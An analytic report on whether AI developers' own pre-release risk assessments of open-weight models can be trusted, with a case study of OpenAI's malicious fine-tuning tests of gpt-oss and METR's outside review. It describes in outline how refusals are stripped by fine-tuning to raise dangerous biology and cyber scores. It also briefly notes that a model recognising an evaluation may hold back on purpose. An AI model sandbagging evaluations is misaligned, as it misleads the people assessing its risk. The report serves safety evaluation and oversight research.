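# Credibility of Developers' Own Risk Assessments Before Releasing Open Weights

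## What a pre-release risk assessment is and why its author's interest matters

A pre-release risk assessment is the set of tests and judgements that the developer of an AI model uses to estimate the model's dangers before releasing it. For advanced models, developers concentrate on whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The developer usually picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, and it also gains from releasing it. This conflict of interest matters most when the developer plans to publish the model itself for anyone to download, because no later correction can undo a mistake.

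### Open weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send questions to the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online, where anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training process. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that itself releases weights. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and they let researchers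 study a model's internals, which closed services rarely allow.

Users adapt a downloaded model mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on extra data. Fine-tuning can add a skill, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal is one of several safeguards against misuse. The developer of a closed model uses several together: it trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers, and monitors for suspicious accounts. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth, where one safeguard catches what another misses.

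Most safeguards no longer apply once a model is downloaded. Filters and monitoring run outside the model file, so a user can leave them off. The trained refusals stay in the weights, but the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that they can be removed with a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, surveyed attempts to build refusals that are harder to remove. They found that designers often reported resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, while the best defences held for only several hundred training steps when other people attacked them. A single step can use many examples, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the finding is an early sign that a safety claim can look weaker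 when someone other than its author tests it.

A developer also cannot recall open weights after releasing them. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering the model, every existing copy would still work.

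The developer tests one file, but the danger also lies in the altered versions that other people will make from it, which nobody assesses before use. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could produce. Few developers come near that standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices suited to open release. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

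Governments do not reliably review open-weight models themselves. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, published in the Washington Examiner the same month, defends the exemption on the grounds that a pre-release review can examine a defined product, whereas an open-weight model can change after it is released. That is a fair point, but it applies just as much to the developer's own assessment, which is the only one left if the government does not review the model.

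### How an interest in release can tilt each step

AI companies compete on capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own products are too dangerous to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "structural conflict of interest" and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. The paper is mainly about closed models, but developers of open weights also face launch dates and competitors. This conflict can bias an assessment even when every employee is honest, because assessments involve many choices with more than one defensible answer, and people who want to release the model have a reason to find the convenient answer persuasive.

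Before testing a model, the developer has to imagine an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how twelve developers do this in their published safety policies. Magic named a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have largely not made such disclosures. Testing the model as released looks sufficient if the attacker is a lone novice, but a developer that expects a professional team has to spend weeks fine-tuning its own model for harm. Zhang notes that whether a test counts the best of five attempts or the best of a hundred should also depend on how much time and money the attacker has. The novice is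 a poor assumption for open weights, since Tse and colleagues observe that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for everybody else.

The developer then tests the model. It can give the model exam questions, ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial comparing a group of people who use the model with a group who don't. Many tests are proxy evaluations, which use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Small design details change the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model that scored 90% on a test of bias scored 99% on the same questions when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, and format alone shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Those were general safety tests, and the effect on weapons tests may be larger or smaller. The developer also decides which version of the model to test.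 In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier assessments for studying only the version that the developer released. In response, they used malicious fine-tuning, which meant training OpenAI's model as an attacker might.

Then somebody has to get the model to do its best, which the field calls elicitation. This mostly takes time, skill and computing power. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of computing power at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, by giving models far more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than tests normally allow.

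| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure rests on twelve problems, and gains varied considerably between models. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, though, all ten models that the team tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A low score at a normal budget may therefore reflect the budget rather than the model's ability. Such an underestimate need not be deliberate. A team will look for a fault in the test if its model scores alarmingly high, but has less reason to do so if the score is low and it has a launch to prepare. If teams double-check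 only the bad news, the final number will be too low even if each check is honest. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a partial remedy. The developer documents its elicitation, an independent reviewer reads that record along with transcripts of individual runs, and a cautious threshold allows for capabilities the testers failed to elicit.

The threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy demands stronger safeguards or no release. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published frameworks describing such tests and the measures that would follow, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies write their own thresholds, often in words such as "non-expert" or "moderately skilled", so somebody must decide whether a score of, say, 60% on a virology exam meets that description. The developer may compare the model with human specialists, a web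 search, or models that people can already download, and the last comparison can make a capable model seem to add little. Zhang wants developers to specify the assumed attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial, and the same reasoning applies to the score that counts as reaching the threshold. Tse and colleagues add that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer has no controls left after release to compensate for an error.

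After the assessment, the company decides whether to release the model fully, limit access to vetted users, or not release it at all. A delay hurts the company at once, while misuse would come later and mostly hurt other people, and investigators might never trace it to a particular download. A manager weighing a borderline result feels the harm from delay far more sharply than the possible harm from misuse.

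Finally, the company publishes an account of what it did, usually in a model card or technical report. Brundage and colleagues say that public information seldom includes a test's exact conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld unwelcome findings. Even when outsiders take part, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

How much these pressures bias AI risk assessments is still unknown. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. Researchers in other industries have studied whether testers report differently when the tested firm pays them, but there is less evidence for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research that builds on existing work about auditors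 to study how conflicts of interest and unconscious bias affect AI evaluators.

### The case for self-assessment

It makes sense for developers to do this work because often nobody else can do it as well. The people who trained a model know what data went into it and which methods raise its scores. They have the computing power and training software to build a dangerous version, and they hold the weights before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for outside audits, concede that the company has insider access while independent assessors often see too little to judge the risk. An impartial outsider who can only send questions to a model may still miss what a fine-tuned copy could do.

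Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore wanted developers to be responsible for producing the basic risk model, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend it with their own information. On this view, self-assessment is a necessary first draft. It also keeps the expense with the company that creates the risk and limits how many people handle dangerous information, such as instructions for modifying a virus.

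Developers also have a reputation to lose, and they have sometimes published findings against their own interest. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models in 2025 because their internal tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Zhang reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. These cases are evidence that companies do not always find their own products safe.

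However, they are all closed models. A company that finds a worrying ability in a closed model can add filters and monitoring and still sell access the same month. With open weights, those measures are not part of the downloaded file, so the same finding may mean giving up the release, which would hurt the company much more. Reputation also works differently for open weights, because anyone can download the model and check the developer's claims, which ought to discourage careless ones. But people can check only after the release, and a criminal who runs a copy on a private machine leaves no record that would embarrass the developer.

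### What a "below threshold" result is worth

The developer's advantages in staff, computing power and access help only if it uses them. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much depends on that.

Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance that a model is above the danger threshold, and that the test never fails a safe model. Then imagine 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous and 800 safe.

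A thorough test that detects 90% of the 200 dangerous models catches 180 and misses 20. Those 20 pass along with the 800 safe models, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. A weak test that detects 40% catches 80 and misses 120, so the chance is 120 in 920, or about 13%. In general, if the prior chance that a model is dangerous is *p* and the test's detection rate is *d*, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

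Both developers would truthfully report that their model tested below the threshold. The thorough test cut the risk by a factor of eight and the weak one by about a third, but a reader who does not know how hard each developer tried cannot tell them apart. The remaining risk also depends on the prior chance. If that is 50%, which may be more accurate for a model close to the frontier, a pass leaves about 9% after the thorough test and 37.5% after the weak one.

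*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reports a similar result from a more elaborate simulation, in which a developer tests its models repeatedly as they improve. The simulation compares two scenarios with different detection rates. In one version, the rate falls to 0.1 beyond a certain level of danger, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. The chance of never noticing that the models had crossed the danger line was then around 10% in one scenario and 40% in the other.

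*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when harms are so rare that a clean result carries little information, only a more sensitive way of detecting them helps, and repeating the same weak test does not. The value of *d* can also vary for the same test, because a model that recognises an evaluation may hold back on purpose. The developer may not know the value of *d* for a real assessment. Outsiders almost never learn it, so they have to infer it from how the developer worked.

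### Six questions to put to every case

1. Which version of the model did the developer test? It may have tested the model with its refusals intact, a copy without them, or a copy that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible.
2. Who set the pass mark, and when? A threshold that the company recorded before testing is harder to bend than one it interpreted afterwards.
3. What did the developer compare the model with? Human experts, internet searches and rival models can each lead to a different verdict on the same score.
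4. What did outsiders see? Access can mean a finished summary, the raw results, or the weights and enough time to run tests of their own.
5. Who controlled publication? An outside reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish a criticism offers less assurance than one who doesn't.
6. What did later tests find? Once the weights are public, other people can repeat the work, and their results are the nearest thing to a check on the original assessment.

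## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as its staff could make them, and tested those copies alongside the version it planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in a research paper. OpenAI also reported the tests more briefly in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the two accounts conflict in a few places.

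### The threshold and the assumed attacker

OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge new models: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, below High in both biology and cybersecurity, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. An open-weight model only somewhat better than o3 might therefore have reached High in biology.

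Wallace and colleagues examined how gpt-oss compared with existing models and how far someone could raise its scores after downloading it. They did not aim to decide whether the model should be released. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that even the maliciously trained model stayed below the High capability level.

OpenAI imagined the attacker as a capable technical team that knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers), can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The team cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it can do a lot of further training on an existing one.

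The biology threshold concerns novices, but assuming a highly skilled attacker is still reasonable because a skilled team can alter an open-weight model and repost it for novices to use. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their result should be an upper estimate of what a novice working alone could get from the model.

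### How OpenAI trained the dangerous versions

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to almost zero, while the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while reasoning, and added biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model trailed human specialists most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team created extra training data for that skill.

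For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. It trained the model on 264 challenges, including high-school and college levels, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. The model could again browse the web, so the team blocked sites that carried solutions, and it saw no cheating.

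### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. One asks multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down. Another asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA asks the model to spot mistakes in published laboratory protocols, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with protocols that scientists had used themselves and that do not appear online. Wallace and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

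| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| refusals removed, with browsing and extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
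| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking are open-weight models from Chinese developers. They had no web browser in these tests.

Most of the improvement in gpt-oss came from the cheapest changes, removing refusals and adding browsing. The original model refused the long-form questions, so removing refusals raised its score from zero to 62.5%. Browsing accounts for nearly all the gain on tacit knowledge. The extra biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points per test. An attacker without specialist data could therefore have come within five points of OpenAI's worst case on every test by only removing refusals and connecting the model to the web, so the seven-figure budget matters less than it first appears to. The small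 gain from biology training could mean that gpt-oss was already close to the limit of its ability, or that OpenAI's biology data was not very good.

The fully trained model was about level with o3 on the long-form questions but trailed it by 11 and 6.5 points on the two protocol tests, where it also scored below OpenAI's benchmark for human specialists. The accounts conflict on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, but o3 is about one point ahead in the scores above, and OpenAI names o3 as the top scorer in the model card. The paper covers a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, which may explain some of these small differences, though a one-point difference is within the noise anyway.

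SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues report that on four automated tests, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI reports in the model card that SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both can be true because SecureBio's wider assessment also included design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help. But the model card omits that gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the automated tests.

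An online summary of Wallace and colleagues' paper lists SecureBio's scores for each test. The 3-to-5-point lead over the DeepSeek system appears on only three of the four tests, where the fully trained gpt-oss is ahead by 3.0 to 4.8 points. On the fourth, which covers virology troubleshooting, it scores 36.4%, below both the DeepSeek system (44.8%) and the version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed (42.2%). The virology test had 101 questions, so gaps of this size could be chance. Still, there is no sign in these scores that the extra biology training improved the model's virology, and they suggest that the fully trained version was not always the most capable.

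OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had its biology data halved. After the same training to remove refusals, the two performed about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues point out that other teams have had more success with filtering, and that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so the failure may lie in how OpenAI did it.

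### Results in cybersecurity

The extra training improved the model's hacking ability much less. Wallace and colleagues found a slight improvement on professional-level challenges, which could have been due to chance. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the small gain in cybersecurity. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but the original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Browsing did not help either. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or giving up on promising approaches and guessing, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

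The team also tried to raise the score in other ways, for example by training on successful solutions from a stronger model, or having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these added more than four points. More attempts would help, but only slowly. The main test counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what would happen with more, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

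share solved in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ

Here *p* is the inferred chance of success in one attempt. If attempts were independent, α would be 1 and *m* would be the number of attempts. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt helps less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues argue that so many failures would deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system. They concede that a well-funded group could tolerate them when working offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws.

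The best evidence that gpt-oss was below High in cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI rated four of the five scenarios easy and one medium, but no model solved any of them unaided. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison but expected a professional to solve all five.

The two accounts differ on what happened when the testers gave the models hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with hints. OpenAI states in the model card that no model, including gpt-oss, solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The model card counts only one attempt with hints and the paper may have counted more, which may explain the difference. The difference matters because a model that succeeds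 with a rough plan could help a human attacker who can supply one, even if the model cannot work alone.

### Did OpenAI find the worst case?

OpenAI had good reasons to think that its fine-tuning had come close to the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Few attackers could match its training methods, which it also uses for its own leading models. gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring modest improvements in particular areas but no leap in general ability. In biology, they had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which brought no improvement.

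They nonetheless list several ways in which they may have underestimated the model:

- Their training sets were small and uneven. The cybersecurity set had many cryptography puzzles but no real examples of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker.
- Their tool set-ups were simple: a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have got better results with software that keeps track of the model's progress and hands parts of a task to other copies.
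- An attacker could put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that this would not bring a quick gain, but nobody on the team tried it.

The simple tools are the most worrying of these limitations for cybersecurity, because better surrounding software might correct faults like poor time management and giving up early. OpenAI's attempts at this were limited, so the model's low cybersecurity scores may partly reflect the software around it.

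Wallace and colleagues also assume an attacker with a seven-figure budget but do not report how much computing their own training runs used, so outsiders cannot tell how closely OpenAI matched that budget. The study has a second limitation, which is that it concentrated on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other ways to alter a downloaded model, such as removing parts of it or merging it with another model, and warn that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. This second limitation matters less for gpt-oss, whose refusals had already failed completely, than for any developer that uses the same method to show that its safeguards are sturdy.

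The study also leaves out parts of what OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement. To reach High capability in that category, a model would have to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. They argue that gpt-oss was far from that threshold and that its ordinary training already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released model and a version without refusals on such tasks, and both fell short of High. The omission is reasonable, although it rests on a judgement that more training would not have helped much. The study has a less obvious gap in OpenAI's "biological and chemical" category. Some of the training data concerned chemistry, but the tests that Wallace and colleagues describe are about biology.

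### Whether "below o3" means "safe enough"

OpenAI's case rests partly on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The maliciously trained gpt-oss scored below or about level with o3, so OpenAI reasoned that it was probably below High too. That conclusion is only as reliable as OpenAI's own judgement of o3.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* (2025), a forum post about gpt-oss-120b, questions that step. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High capability in biological and related weapons, and about a 35% chance for o3. By these estimates, OpenAI was comparing its open model with one that might itself have reached the High threshold. Greenblatt was fairly satisfied with the tests and with how OpenAI presented them, though he described the effort to draw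 out the model's abilities as low to moderate. He objected that tests like these cannot rule out High capability, however well OpenAI runs them.

The percentages are one person's guesses. One commenter on the post thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss heavily to do well on standard tests, and that the model did much worse on unfamiliar ones, made things up constantly, and posed next to no risk. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, argued that written tests miss manual skills, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. For that reason, a model that passes every written test may still be little use to a novice at the bench, and a low written score is weak evidence that a model would not help.

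*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) avoids part of this problem by testing real novices. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models are the right generation to compare with gpt-oss, and the trial is better evidence of how much models help novices than any of OpenAI's written tests. However, it came out six months after gpt-oss was released, so it could not have informed the release decision. A trial of this size can also miss a modest effect, and the participants did not use a version of gpt-oss trained for harm.

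### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI argued both that gpt-oss was below High and that releasing it would add little to the danger from open-weight models that people could already download. The second argument is about marginal risk, the extra danger from one more release, rather than absolute risk, the total danger from a model whatever else is available. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once open weights are out. This reasoning makes more sense applied to rival models, since nobody can recall those either and an attacker would have them whether or not OpenAI published its own. For gpt-oss itself, the same limit seems like a reason to worry more about absolute risk.

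The biology scores only partly support OpenAI's conclusion in the model card that, on most tests, an existing open model came near to matching the maliciously trained gpt-oss. This is clearly true of two of the four tests. Kimi K2 came within about a point of the trained model on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 beat it on the long-form questions. However, the best rival scored 4.4 points lower on ProtocolQA and 7.3 points lower on TroubleshootingBench. Even before the malicious training, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench.

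The two exceptions are also probably the more informative tests. Once a model stops refusing, it far exceeds OpenAI's estimate for human specialists on the long-form questions, so that test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. The protocol tests still do, and they are closer to the practical problems a novice would face. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) that at least one of OpenAI's biology comparisons showed a potentially substantial jump.

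Rival models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because OpenAI's team did not fine-tune them for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do, but argue that it strengthens their conclusion, since a rival that matches gpt-oss without such tuning is as capable. The tacit knowledge scores support this. Without browsing, gpt-oss with its refusals removed scored 67.0%, below all three rivals, so its lead on that test came from the browser. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, gives further reason to expect the rivals to improve if modified. It reports that removing safeguards from older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models raised dangerous capabilities substantially, and by more in larger models.

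The reply is weaker for TroubleshootingBench, where all the malicious training together raised gpt-oss's score by only 2.7 points. If the same training had helped DeepSeek R1 equally, R1 would have scored about 21%, still more than four points behind gpt-oss. R1's lack of fine-tuning therefore probably does not explain gpt-oss's lead.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and added Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the study. According to OpenAI, these two models had improved enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. OpenAI was right to include them, since an attacker could download them, but they changed the result on only one of the four tests above. Kimi K2 closed a seven-point gap on tacit knowledge, while DeepSeek R1 remained the strongest rival on both protocol tests. SecureBio had finished its work before the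 two models came out, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with other open-weight models, reasoning that even the best released models were well below High. Their claim that the release added little cyber risk therefore depends on gpt-oss being weak at cybersecurity in absolute terms.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. Mowshowitz raises this difference but is unsure how much it matters to someone with harmful aims. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how easily a model can be run or fine-tuned, which could affect its marginal risk. If two models have equal scores but only one runs on hardware a small group can afford, releasing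 that one adds some danger.

### How small steps add up

Even if measured perfectly, marginal risk alone would not be enough to justify a release. Each new model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total keeps growing. On TroubleshootingBench, the maliciously trained gpt-oss model scored 25.7%, which was 7.3 points above the best open rival. Two more releases with increases of the same size would raise the score to about 40%, past the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as its mark for human specialists. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open models to High capability or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

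Competing developers can use each other's releases to justify their own. OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss by pointing to Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, and the developers of those models can now point to gpt-oss. Mowshowitz observes that if careless developers keep raising the risk from available open models, a careful developer can justify matching them. He also acknowledges that one company's restraint changes little if several others will publish whatever they build. Both points seem right, so the argument that a model adds little marginal risk is hard to rebut for a single release, but it allows risk to keep rising if every developer uses it.

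OpenAI's defence is that gpt-oss had to pass two tests, staying below High in absolute terms and adding little to what was already available. A fixed absolute limit would stop the series of small steps, however many developers took part. Mowshowitz called this combination the right rule for a company that has decided to publish weights, provided that a different result would have stopped the release. Outsiders cannot check that condition. In the first version of their abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. Readers cannot learn from either version what result would have kept the weights private.

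The absolute limit also has to hold when open models reach it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. If the lag applied to biology too, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a gap that has since closed further. A developer whose model has reached the limit will be tempted to justify release by the marginal argument alone.

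Two months before gpt-oss was released, Greenblatt (2025) guessed in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. He still thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep far more powerful AI under control. He later estimated that gpt-oss itself would cause about 2,000 additional deaths, and he tentatively supported its release. He noted that this estimate would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models, or if the others were at least as careful. This is the marginal argument, in which a release looks less harmful partly because other companies have already taken similar risks.

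All these numbers are highly uncertain, and someone less worried about losing control of AI could start from the same estimates and reject the release. In his June post, Greenblatt also calls it "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to release weights that have a reasonable chance of being above this level, unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. OpenAI invited outside comment on its methods but judged the merits of releasing the weights itself. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator that took part, did not assess those merits.

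### Why few others have repeated it

Critics of open release gave OpenAI credit for the study. Mowshowitz, who thought publishing the models was a huge mistake for other reasons, called fine-tuning a mandatory part of safety testing for open models. His main objection was that competitors could learn from gpt-oss how OpenAI trains its models, a risk that the MFT study did not try to measure. Mowshowitz also quotes David Manheim, who opposes open release of the most advanced models and thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, "a very low bar".

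In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warned that without such tests, developers can miss dangerous abilities and have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good on the released version.

Cost is one likely reason. The method needs specialist data and a team that can train a large model well, and even OpenAI decided it could not afford to do the same for every rival. A bad result could also stop the release. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI once committed to testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, failed to do it, and quietly dropped the commitment after he pointed out the failure.

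Outsiders can check only part of what OpenAI did. Anyone can run ordinary benchmarks on the published weights, as Borislav Mavrin has done with gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI sensibly withheld the maliciously trained weights, since publishing them would have saved attackers the work, but this means nobody outside the company can rerun the central tests on the models that produced the results. Wallace and colleagues also describe the training only in outline, to avoid giving attackers instructions, and some of the data and test questions are private. An independent laboratory could train its own dangerous version of gpt-oss from the public weights. A higher score than OpenAI's would show that the company had underestimated the risk, but a lower one might only mean that the laboratory was worse at the training.

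## The outside review of the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer science professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, to examine its malicious fine-tuning. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, Kang studies the dangerous capabilities of AI agents, and his work includes CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can find and exploit real software flaws. METR later published its own account of the review, which outsiders can compare with OpenAI's. The two accounts largely agree on what OpenAI changed but disagree on whether OpenAI had made clear which results would count as High capability.

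### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged the three to "independently review and validate" its method. METR describes a narrower job. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of Wallace and colleagues' paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the closed model on which it had first tried malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers could then question Wallace and colleagues in a one-hour session. They sent in their recommendations, which OpenAI then took into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

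METR therefore commented on a trial run with o4-mini instead of gpt-oss. That was a reasonable way to judge the method, because the two models are about equally capable, and poor training data or a badly designed test would cause trouble with either. But METR could not have spotted a fault that arose only when OpenAI trained gpt-oss, and it had to rely on the published paper to judge how OpenAI responded to its advice.

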